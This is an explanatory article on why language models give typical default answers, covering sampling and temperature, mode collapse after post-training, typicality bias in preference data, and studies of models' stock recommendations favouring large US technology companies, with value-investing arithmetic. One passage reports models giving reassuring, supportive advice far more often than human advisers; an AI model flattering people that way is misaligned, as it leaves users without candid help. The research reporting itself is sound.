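# Default answers in language models, and how framing, personas and explicit criteria change their investment analysis

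## What is a default answer, and what would a value investor look for instead?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, again and again, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind, and some of their users ask them which shares to buy. What comes back depends partly on how much the request, or prompt, specifies. Here is one request put four ways:

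- "Suggest five stocks."
- "Suggest five stocks, choosing as a value investor would."
- "You are Warren Buffett. Suggest five stocks."
- "Suggest five stocks with ten straight years of profit, debt below half of equity, and a price at least 25% below your estimate of what the business is worth. Show the estimate."

The bare version gives only the task, and the model's response is its *default answer*. Adding "as a value investor would" supplies a *stance*, a stated approach to the task. "You are Warren Buffett" supplies a *persona*, a role or identity for the model to adopt, here that of the longtime head of the holding company Berkshire Hathaway. Stances and personas are both kinds of *framing*, which is wording or context that changes how a task is presented without changing its facts. The last version states *explicit criteria*, the measures, thresholds or weights by which the model must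 judge. Criteria go further than framing because a reader can check whether a suggested company meets them.

Published experiments rarely separate these so cleanly. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) came close to the bare version by asking 11 models for ranked top-five lists; artificial intelligence appeared in 41% of the investment lists. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, used what it calls a naïve query, which names no method or measure but still tells the model to act as a financial manager. Its structured prompt lists six drivers of returns, with two measures for each and fixed weights. These criteria are explicit, but they are hardly a value investor's. The price-to-earnings ratio makes up 60% of a valuation component that counts for 20% of the final score,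 so it accounts for 12%, the same share as news sentiment.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A list of five stocks takes many such draws, and each company already on the list changes the probabilities for the next.

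*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, a probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three names can follow "My first pick is":

| Continuation | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| Deere | 11% | 20% | 26% |

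As the temperature T approaches zero, the model picks Apple every time. Deere doesn't become more likely than Apple at any temperature. Raising the temperature therefore makes the answers more varied, but not because the model has looked more closely at Deere.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly often produces little variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A every time. On some of their tasks, the scores of the top two options were more than 14 units apart, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, a gap of 14 still means odds of about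 1,100 to one, and 70/30 odds would require a temperature near 17. Yet when they asked the same model to write down the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30. A model can evidently have usable information about the less likely answers and almost never give one. The same seems likely to hold for shares, and if it does, a short list of familiar companies is weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the others.

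A model's answers to the same prompt can still differ slightly at temperature zero, although that setting should make them identical. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, attributes the differences to arithmetic rounding, the way servers batch requests, and hardware. Many services also ignore the setting. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, requested temperature zero from 105 models and found that the answers of 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied as much as before.

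Two runs of the same prompt can give different answers, so anyone who changes a prompt needs to know how large that difference is. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), the recommended share of stocks in a household's savings differed by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points between two runs of an identical prompt, depending on the model. Changing only the household's stated tolerance for risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. The difference between identical runs is called the *noise floor*, and a change in the answer can be attributed to a stance or persona only if it is larger than that.

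The probabilities come from two phases of training. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. Given "Suggest five stocks", a base model may well produce a second question, as if continuing a forum post. *Post-training* on example answers, human preferences or rewards then turns the base model into an assistant that replies, and also changes which reply is most likely. Parikh gave the prompt "Pick a word" to successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish the intermediate stages. The base version never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid tries. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, "serendipity" was the most common answer, with 27 of 198.

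### Three meanings of "average"

People often describe a default answer as the average view, and the word covers at least three different things.

The mean opinion, the most common answer and the most popular object are different things. If half of a group of analysts think a share is worth $20 and half think $80, the mean is $50, a figure that none of them gave. The most common answer, or mode, is the stock named most often when each analyst is asked to name one. The most popular object might be the most widely held share or the largest company, which is a fact about the market and doesn't depend on what people say when asked.

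A default answer is usually closest to the mode. Parikh's census gives the cleanest evidence, because it counts exact one-word answers, so nobody has to judge whether two replies are similar. The census ran 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" on the 105 models, up to eight times each, from July to October 2026. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers and "hammer" 95% of the tool answers. The models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 46% of the time, though they could have picked any English word. When many answers would do but models concentrate on one or a few, researchers call it *mode collapse*.

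Popularity does not explain these results well, at least if word frequency is a fair measure of it. The models' favourite answer was the one most common in English text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", for example, but it was only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. A program that picked from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text would have given the models' favourite 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. Frequency did matter for which words appeared at all.

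The models' most common answer often differs from the most common human one. Parikh compared the models with published norms that record the first example US undergraduates gave for each category in about 2004. Models and people shared a top answer in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. People also agreed with each other far less than the models did. Across 20 categories, the top answer made up 36% of people's first responses, against 69% for the models. The two tasks do not match exactly, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

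*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) instead defines a default using the mean, largely because it is easier to estimate, and reports that the mean, the mode and similar summaries moved together in its experiment. It also gives the usual caution that the mean may not match any actual output. For example, if every output scores either 0 or 1 for toxicity, the mean can be 0.5. The mode describes stock picks better because picks such as Apple and Deere can't be averaged.

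For longer answers, the mode is an idea that can be worded in different ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. The answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Their method relies on software that scores how similar two texts are. Parikh notes that other researchers have disputed how much such scores prove, though some of the effect remained under those researchers' stricter test.

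With stocks, a model's most common answer is often also a popular company, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Microsoft was among the top three stocks by recommended amount for all seven models they tested, all now old. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) also reports a leaning toward large companies. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since Apple was in the top two for six of Zhi and colleagues' models while Llama 3.1 showed no such preference for it.

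A model asked for something less typical may still give a default answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A request for value stocks could similarly return the companies that writers most often mention alongside value investing, without anyone having valued them.

### What a value investor calculates

Value investors estimate how much cash a business will yield to its owners and what that cash is worth today. *DBOT* (2025), a paper on AI for long-term investing, traces the method to *Security Analysis* (1934) by Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who later taught Warren Buffett. *Warren Buffett on Business* (Connors, 2013) reprints Buffett's definition of *intrinsic value* as the discounted value of the cash that owners can take out of a business over the rest of its life. Discounting converts future money into its value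 today. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year will pay $100 today for $110 a year from now.

Take a company that will yield $5 of cash per share next year, with that cash growing 2% a year indefinitely, and an investor who requires 10%. The first payment is worth 5/1.10 = $4.55 today. The second is 5.10/1.10², or $4.21, and the third $3.91. Each is worth about 7% less than the one before, so the endless series has a finite sum:

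value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate) = 5 / (0.10 − 0.02) = $62.50

The formula works only while growth stays below the discount rate. If the share trades at $45, the buyer pays $17.50, or 28%, less than the estimate. This gap is the *margin of safety*, which allows for error in the estimate.

It may be wrong by a good deal:

| Assumed growth | Intrinsic value | Margin of safety at $45 |
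|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50.00 | 10% |
| 2% | $62.50 | 28% |
| 4% | $83.33 | 46% |

Only the gap between the two rates matters, so raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% lowers the value by as much as cutting growth from 2% to zero. Nearly half of the $62.50 comes from cash more than ten years away, which nobody can check today. Buffett calls intrinsic value an estimate in a passage from Berkshire's manual for shareholders, reposted in My Investing Notes' *What does intrinsic value mean?* (2009). He expects two people with the same facts, even himself and his partner Charlie Munger, to reach slightly different figures.

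The analyst's job, then, is to defend the assumptions. It sometimes helps to start with the price and work out the growth rate it implies. At a 10% discount rate, $45 is a fair price if annual cash flow shrinks by about 1.1% a year forever. A buyer who is sure the business will do better than that doesn't need to be sure of 2% growth.

Some investors also insist on estimating a company's value before looking at its share price, so that the price doesn't influence the estimate. FutureSearch's *Automating Warren Buffett*, the company's account of its own stock-valuation tool, describes this approach. The obvious objection, which FutureSearch also raises, is that the market price already combines the forecasts of many investors. A value investor has to believe that the market price is sometimes wrong, and needs a reason to think so in the particular case.

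Investors also use several quicker measures in place of the full calculation. *Earnings yield* is a year's profit per share divided by the share price, the inverse of the price-to-earnings ratio. If the example company also reports $5 of profit per share, its earnings yield at $45 is 11.1% and its price-to-earnings ratio is 9. But a low ratio can be misleading. At $70 the ratio is 14, and the share is cheap if growth will be 4% but expensive if it will be 2%.

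*Market capitalisation*, the share price times the number of shares, measures a company's size. The personal-finance site Bankrate defines large-cap companies as those worth roughly $10 billion or more, though it notes that there is no official cutoff. The example company's margin of safety is 28% whether it has 100 million shares and a market capitalisation of $4.5 billion, or a billion shares and a market capitalisation of $45 billion, which would make it large-cap.

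"Common stock" means ordinary shares, not the stocks most people buy. The US government's investor-education page *Stocks* explains that common stock usually carries a vote, whereas holders of preferred stock usually have no vote and receive their dividends first. Value investors buy common stock like everyone else, including shares of large, famous companies when the price is low enough. They differ in judging a stock by its value rather than by the attention it gets. A *meme stock*, whose price and trading follow attention on social media, is the extreme case of attention, but it still has an intrinsic value that someone could estimate.

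*FundaPod* (2026), which describes a system for writing investment memos, shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ. The system wrote two memos on the chipmaker NVIDIA from identical evidence. The thesis of the generic memo covers revenue growth, profit margins and customers' spending on data centres, but not the share price. The memo written with a Buffett persona concludes "Don't Buy" because there is no margin of safety at $235 a share, a market capitalisation of $5.70 trillion. It gives roughly $77 to $115 as the price that would justify a serious second look. That range is hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that nobody in Buffett's position could reliably estimate ten years of NVIDIA's earnings. The comparison covers only one company and one pair of memos. It also cannot separate the effect of Buffett's name from that of the written criteria, because the persona came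 with an eight-question checklist and a margin-of-safety calculator.

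## Why do models give typical answers when the prompt says little?

Both phases of training shape a model's default answers. A base model learns from text that covers some subjects far more than others, so some answers start out more likely. Post-training then usually concentrates the model's responses on a few of those answers. This concentration seems to have the larger effect, and researchers only partly agree on why it happens.

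### What the training text contributes

A base model learns to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in the training text. If people write about California more than about Wyoming, "California" becomes a likelier answer to "Name a US state". In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how often each state comes up in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten tries, the model's probabilities were close to those in the text. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence was 0.12, on a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is zero when they match. RedPajama is only a stand-in, since Claude's training text isn't public.

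But when the prompt only asked for a state, models kept answering California and Texas. Uneven coverage alone can't explain this, because a model that answered in proportion to the text would still name Wyoming sometimes, though less often than California. Parikh's word census supports this, since the models gave their most common answers far more often than word frequency would predict.

### How answers narrow during post-training

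Models with published intermediate versions, such as OLMo, let researchers see when the narrowing happens. After a model has imitated example answers, it usually goes through training on preferences, in which it learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. Three groups have followed published models through these stages, each with a different measure:

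- Jang and colleagues told OLMo-2 to answer with stated probabilities, such as 20% for each of five options, and measured the error over 200 answers. An error of 0.4 means that 40% of the answers would have to change to match the target.
- Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3 70B continue poems and scored how different the continuations were from each other.
- Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, counted how often OLMo-3-7B answered personal problems in the same reassuring manner.

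| Stage | OLMo-2: error against target | Tulu 3 70B: diversity of poems | OLMo-3-7B: reassuring replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 45.4% | 26.9% |
| After imitation | 0.32 | 20.8% | 70.2% |
| After preference training | 0.41 | 10.8% | 78.2% |
| Final model | 0.44 | – | 74.0% |

The direction is the same in all three, except for a small reversal at the end for OLMo-3-7B. Base models are not especially good at this either. In three other model families that Jang and colleagues tested, every base model failed on both uneven five-option targets, but each post-trained version still did worse on average than its base model.

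Two further checks suggest that the narrowing comes from learning to be an assistant, not just from more training. Qwen2.5-Coder received trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, and its error was 0.17, slightly below the 0.20 of the base model it started from. The assistant version of the same base model had an error of 0.54. Jang and colleagues also added varying amounts of the weight difference between a base model and its post-trained version to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%.

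The loss of variety from post-training can be partly reversed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that putting some of a base model's original layers back into the post-trained model made its answers to open questions more varied, while nearly all of them stayed correct. Whether post-training also reduces steerability, meaning how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when told to, is a separate question.

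### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the distribution

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. They argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally correct alternatives. Findings in psychology support this idea. People tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read. If raters reward familiarity, a model trained on their ratings will learn to make its answers familiar as well as correct.

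The argument can be made exact. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a reply y, which serves as the measure of how typical the reply is. The reward for a reply is then

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the reply really is and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. If α is zero, they reward quality alone. (The full version has a noise term too, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt and drops out.)

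Preference training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its size. The solution to this problem is well known:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Now substitute the reward from above. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)), which is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Collecting the powers gives

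π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among replies that are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves the base probabilities raised to the power γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has four equally good answers:

| Answer | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
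| A | 40% | 53% | 64% | 84% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.02% |

At γ = 3, where α is twice β, answer D falls from one reply in ten to one in a hundred, although nobody thought it was worse than A. If D is better, its quality advantage must still multiply its odds relative to A by 64 for the two to be equally likely, compared with 4 without the bias.

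Temperature also raises probabilities to a power, and γ = 3 has the same effect as a temperature of one third. So in this small example, a temperature of 3 would restore the original percentages. In practice this would help little, because software applies temperature to each token and not to whole answers, and Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and checked whether the reply to which a base model assigned higher probability also got the higher helpfulness score. It did so more often than chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with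 a standard error of 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

That is good evidence that typicality predicts ratings, but we can't put 0.57 into the formula to get the γ of a real assistant, for two reasons. First, equally correct replies can still differ in quality. Clear writing is probably more likely under a base model, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful, so some of the measured α may actually belong to r_true. Second, the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

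Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets and found that the preferred reply was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker support because they could not match the replies in each pair for correctness. In one of the four datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

### What typicality bias doesn't explain

Typicality bias enters through preference data, but much of the narrowing happens earlier. Tulu lost more than half of its diversity while learning to imitate examples, before any preference training. The result for Mistral 7B v0.3 is also hard to attribute to preference data. Jang and colleagues found an error of 0.45 for this model, against 0.20 for its base model, but public descriptions of it mention imitation and no reinforcement learning from human preferences.

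One possible cause is the imitation step itself. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, a test of how varied models' answers are, argue that standard training on examples inherently pushes a model toward a single response to each prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give good reasons to doubt that this effect is inherent. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For the base model in the example above, this chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. At γ = 3 it is 0.49, or 1.6 times as high. They also divide a model's chance by that of the people it is supposed to resemble. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the model is too varied.

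They tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which is the expected collapse in variety. On programming problems, they compared the structure of solutions and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models produced more varied programs than human programmers did. Further training on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

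Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore also reproduce their variety. If imitation makes a commercial assistant's answers less varied, the examples were probably too few or too alike. This is an inference, since the four models are far smaller than commercial assistants, whose training examples are mostly secret.

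The proof is consistent with the typicality argument. Preference training optimizes for high ratings, not for matching a human distribution, so more data of the same kind would only give a more accurate estimate of the raters' bias.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues used the term "Artificial Hivemind" to describe how a model repeats itself and how different models give similar replies. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each from every model. They used software to score the similarity of every pair of replies, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries.

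Comparing these figures with the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by randomly paired replies to different requests overstates how alike the replies are, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two replies to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a length, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The difference suggests a real effect, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that its random pairs are not a matched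 baseline.

A similar correction applies to another of the original results. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average. If each model had a completely distinct style, the number would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so the observed number is a good deal closer to what completely distinct styles would produce.

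For metaphors about time, however, the critics found more concentration than the original description did. They had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 replies from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected. The weaver, supposedly the centre of a second cluster, appeared in 13.6% and 3.3% respectively. Besides the one dominant answer, there were many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried. Nobody had checked how often people compare time to a river.

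*NoveltyBench* includes human answers to 100 prompts, written by eight of its authors. Asked "What's the best car to get in 2023?", they named eight different cars, while the five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Over the whole benchmark, ten replies to a prompt contained on average 2.9 meaningfully different answers for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

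The 20 models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. Small models often gave the most varied answers, with 6.7 different answers for Llama 3.2 1B, but varied answers can be useless. On a combined score for variety and quality, Llama 3.2 1B got 2.8 out of 10 and GPT-4o got 3.3.

The advice study by Kumar and colleagues used newer models and a much larger human comparison. They collected 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit, along with replies the community had selected, and gave the same situations to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model classified each reply as supportive, constructively challenging, neutral and practical, comforting in a way that bypasses the person's own judgment, or cynical. (The study calls these five approaches "personas", though no prompt assigned the models a role.) The supportive approach accounted for 46.2% of the human replies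 and 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies, depending on the model. When a different model judged the replies, the size of the gap changed, but the models' replies were still supportive more often than the human ones.

Training models to copy the human replies brought the variety back, but the new variety was mostly bad. Where the human adviser had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the copying models' replies were cynical. In a blinded comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each copying model above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time, even when asked which reply would help more in the long run.

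In a better recipe, the model wrote its own text, using the human reply only as a guide to the approach, and was then trained on advice quality. A second group of raters expected this version to help more in the long term than the original assistant, but also saw more potential for harm.

### Asking for more than one answer

A prompt can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues do this by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a model with mode collapse returns the most likely response to whatever the prompt requests. When the prompt requests one joke, that response is the most typical joke, but when it requests a distribution of jokes, the response should resemble the spread of jokes that the base model learned.

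On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured diversity of a direct request. The tests covered models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and larger models gained more than small ones. With Tulu 3 70B after preference training, the method kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept less than a quarter. The method takes more computation because the model has to write several answers, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse ones.

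It's less clear how much the probabilities matter. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while the probabilities seem to have added most of the gain for poems and stories. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*) got the most varied answers when they asked for all of them in a single prompt, rather than one or two at a time. Someone who wants more candidates can reasonably start by asking for a list.

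The method relies on the gap that Jang and colleagues found between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They tried eight ways of getting GPT-4o to draw one answer at a time, including naming its bias and having it reason step by step, and the average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution at once had an error of 0.03, but they stated the target, so the model had little to do but repeat it.

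Their survey test is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it was asked directly how the public would answer, and 0.46 when it was asked to play 100 different respondents, one at a time.

Newer studies also mostly find that models describe a distribution of answers more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled repeatedly. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, the median gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and human answers to text questions was 0.11 when the model described the distribution and 0.29 when researchers sampled it ten times. Part of that difference arises because ten draws can't reproduce a distribution exactly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that most general-purpose models do better when describing the distribution, although models tuned specifically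 on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled.

Asking for originality does less. In *NoveltyBench*, telling a model to give every user a novel answer barely helped, but showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one produced about as much variety as the eight human authors did. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

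A user could ask for 20 shares with probabilities in the same way. At best, the probabilities would show how likely each share is to be given as an answer, not how likely it is to do well.

### Typical does not always mean popular

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found little sign that models simply recommend the most popular consumer brands, although uneven coverage and typicality bias might lead one to expect this. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five product categories, and repeated every request 40 times with web search switched off. Several large brands never appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for cordless drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. How readily consumers think of a brand had little systematic relation to how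 prominently the models recommended it, except to some degree for cruises. For drills and jackets, the models leaned toward premium brands.

The result is evidence against a general popularity bias, but hardly against mode collapse, since all six models included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi in every list of drills. Attention may still matter. Of five measures of a brand's visibility, Google search volume best predicted how prominently the models recommended it, followed by online conversation. Advertising spending added almost nothing once the analysis included the other measures. These are correlations across 82 brands, and both searches and recommendations could reflect something else, such as product quality. Still, they fit the idea that a default depends more on how much people look up and discuss a thing than on how many know or buy it. It is unclear whether stocks follow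 the same pattern as drills.

Malthouse and colleagues also checked whether the models knew the missing brands. When the prompt described a buyer's needs, such as a hobbyist who wants a drill for home projects, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists, up from none. When the prompt borrowed language from Craftsman's own marketing, the share was 81.3%. For L.L.Bean, the figures were 5.4% and 88.5%. Realistic descriptions of a buyer's needs therefore helped Craftsman a fair amount and L.L.Bean very little, though the models evidently had information about both. The marketing prompts are an artificial test, since few shoppers would write that way unless they already had the brand in mind.

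### When the typical answer is the right one

Many questions, such as how to calculate earnings yield, have one correct answer. If most writers get it right, the model should give the typical answer, because more variety would only add mistakes. In the formula above, r_true is then much higher for the correct reply than for any other, so a preference for familiar wording does little harm.

Consistency can also be useful where several answers are defensible. *NoveltyBench* gives healthcare and legal help as areas where users rely on getting the same dependable answer each time. The paper leaves the car question open. A person asked twice would probably recommend the same car, so a model that always names the RAV4 behaves like a consistent individual. But millions of people may be asking that model, and they would all get the same recommendation.

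Choosing a share is a harder case because a good answer depends on facts that a short prompt leaves out, starting with the current price. A typical view, that a company is profitable, well run and likely to grow, may well be accurate. But it doesn't help an investor decide whether to buy the share if the price already reflects it.

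## Which stocks do models favour when no investment stance is given?

Language models given no investment stance mostly recommend large US technology companies that are often in the news. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock recommendations from several models every day, using requests like those of an ordinary household investor. The portfolios leaned toward large companies, shares with *momentum* (those whose price had recently risen more than most), and companies with a low book-to-market ratio, which is the shareholders' equity in a company's accounts divided by its market capitalisation. Researchers usually classify shares with a high ratio as value stocks, so by that rough measure the default answer is the opposite of a value portfolio. However, a low ratio alone doesn't show that a share is priced above its intrinsic value.

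One version of ChatGPT held about 20 assets and kept 18% to 20% of the money in NVIDIA, according to ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), a news report on the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured large technology companies, and many sectors were missing altogether. A summary on the site Altiorem, *AI managed household portfolios*, reports that Gemini held a median of only 4.5 stocks and that the recommended shares had an average beta of 1.6, meaning they tended to rise or fall by 1.6% when the market moved 1%.

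Older models gave similar advice. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, 270 times in total. Each request gave an age and a risk tolerance, but no method for choosing investments. The models put over 93% into US shares, compared with 59% in a benchmark fund that tracks stock markets around the world. They also put a larger share than the fund did into technology and into consumer goods that sell best in good times. Up to 27.92% of the money went into the three shares that investors had traded most in the previous three months, against 9% in the fund. Winder and colleagues call this trend chasing, but heavily traded shares aren't necessarily rising in price, and the largest companies are usually among the most traded.

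In later tests by the same researchers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet concentrated even more on a few sectors. Telling ChatGPT in the prompt to avoid common mistakes, such as a lack of diversification, helped only partly, reducing the US share to about 80%.

Other research is more favourable to the models. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable, though with some bias toward the investor's home country. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied what people bought after a US wealth-management platform introduced an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant raised their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. These investors also asked about risk, retirement and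 taxes, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence on stock picks, but it does suggest that discussing a whole portfolio can lead to quite different investments from asking for five stocks.

### When the arguments are balanced

An open request can't show why a model names NVIDIA, because the model may have good reasons to prefer it. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee and colleagues tried to remove such reasons by giving models equally strong arguments for buying and selling the same share. They used 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, continuously for five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the arguments, with each predicting a price rise or fall of exactly 5%. Six other models then had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. The researchers shuffled the arguments and repeated the question, ten times per company in an earlier version of the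 study.

One prompt gave two arguments for buying Diamondback Energy, an oil producer, and two for selling it. The arguments predicted two 5% gains and two 5% losses, which add up to zero. The model's answer was "buy", on the grounds that the gains outweighed the losses.

The third version of the study measures the direction of such choices with a signed score:

score = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / all decisions

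It runs from −1 for a model that always sells to 1 for a model that always buys. The earlier version dropped the minus sign from negative results, so its score ran from 0 to 1. Here are both scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies:

| Model | Signed, largest | Signed, smallest | Absolute, largest | Absolute, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
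| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

All six models bought the largest companies more often than the smallest. DeepSeek-V3's signed scores correspond to buying about 94% of the time in the largest quarter of companies and 83% in the smallest. For GPT-4.1, the rates were about 55% and 42%.

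The earlier version found no significant size effect for GPT-4.1 because it used an absolute score, which measures how consistently a model decides but not whether it buys or sells. If a model buys one company seven times out of ten and sells another seven times out of ten, the signed scores are 0.4 and −0.4, but the absolute score is 0.4 for both. The absolute score also averages about 0.25, not zero, for an undecided model that tosses a coin ten times per company. With the signed score, the gap between the largest and smallest companies is 0.25 for GPT-4.1, the widest of the six models.

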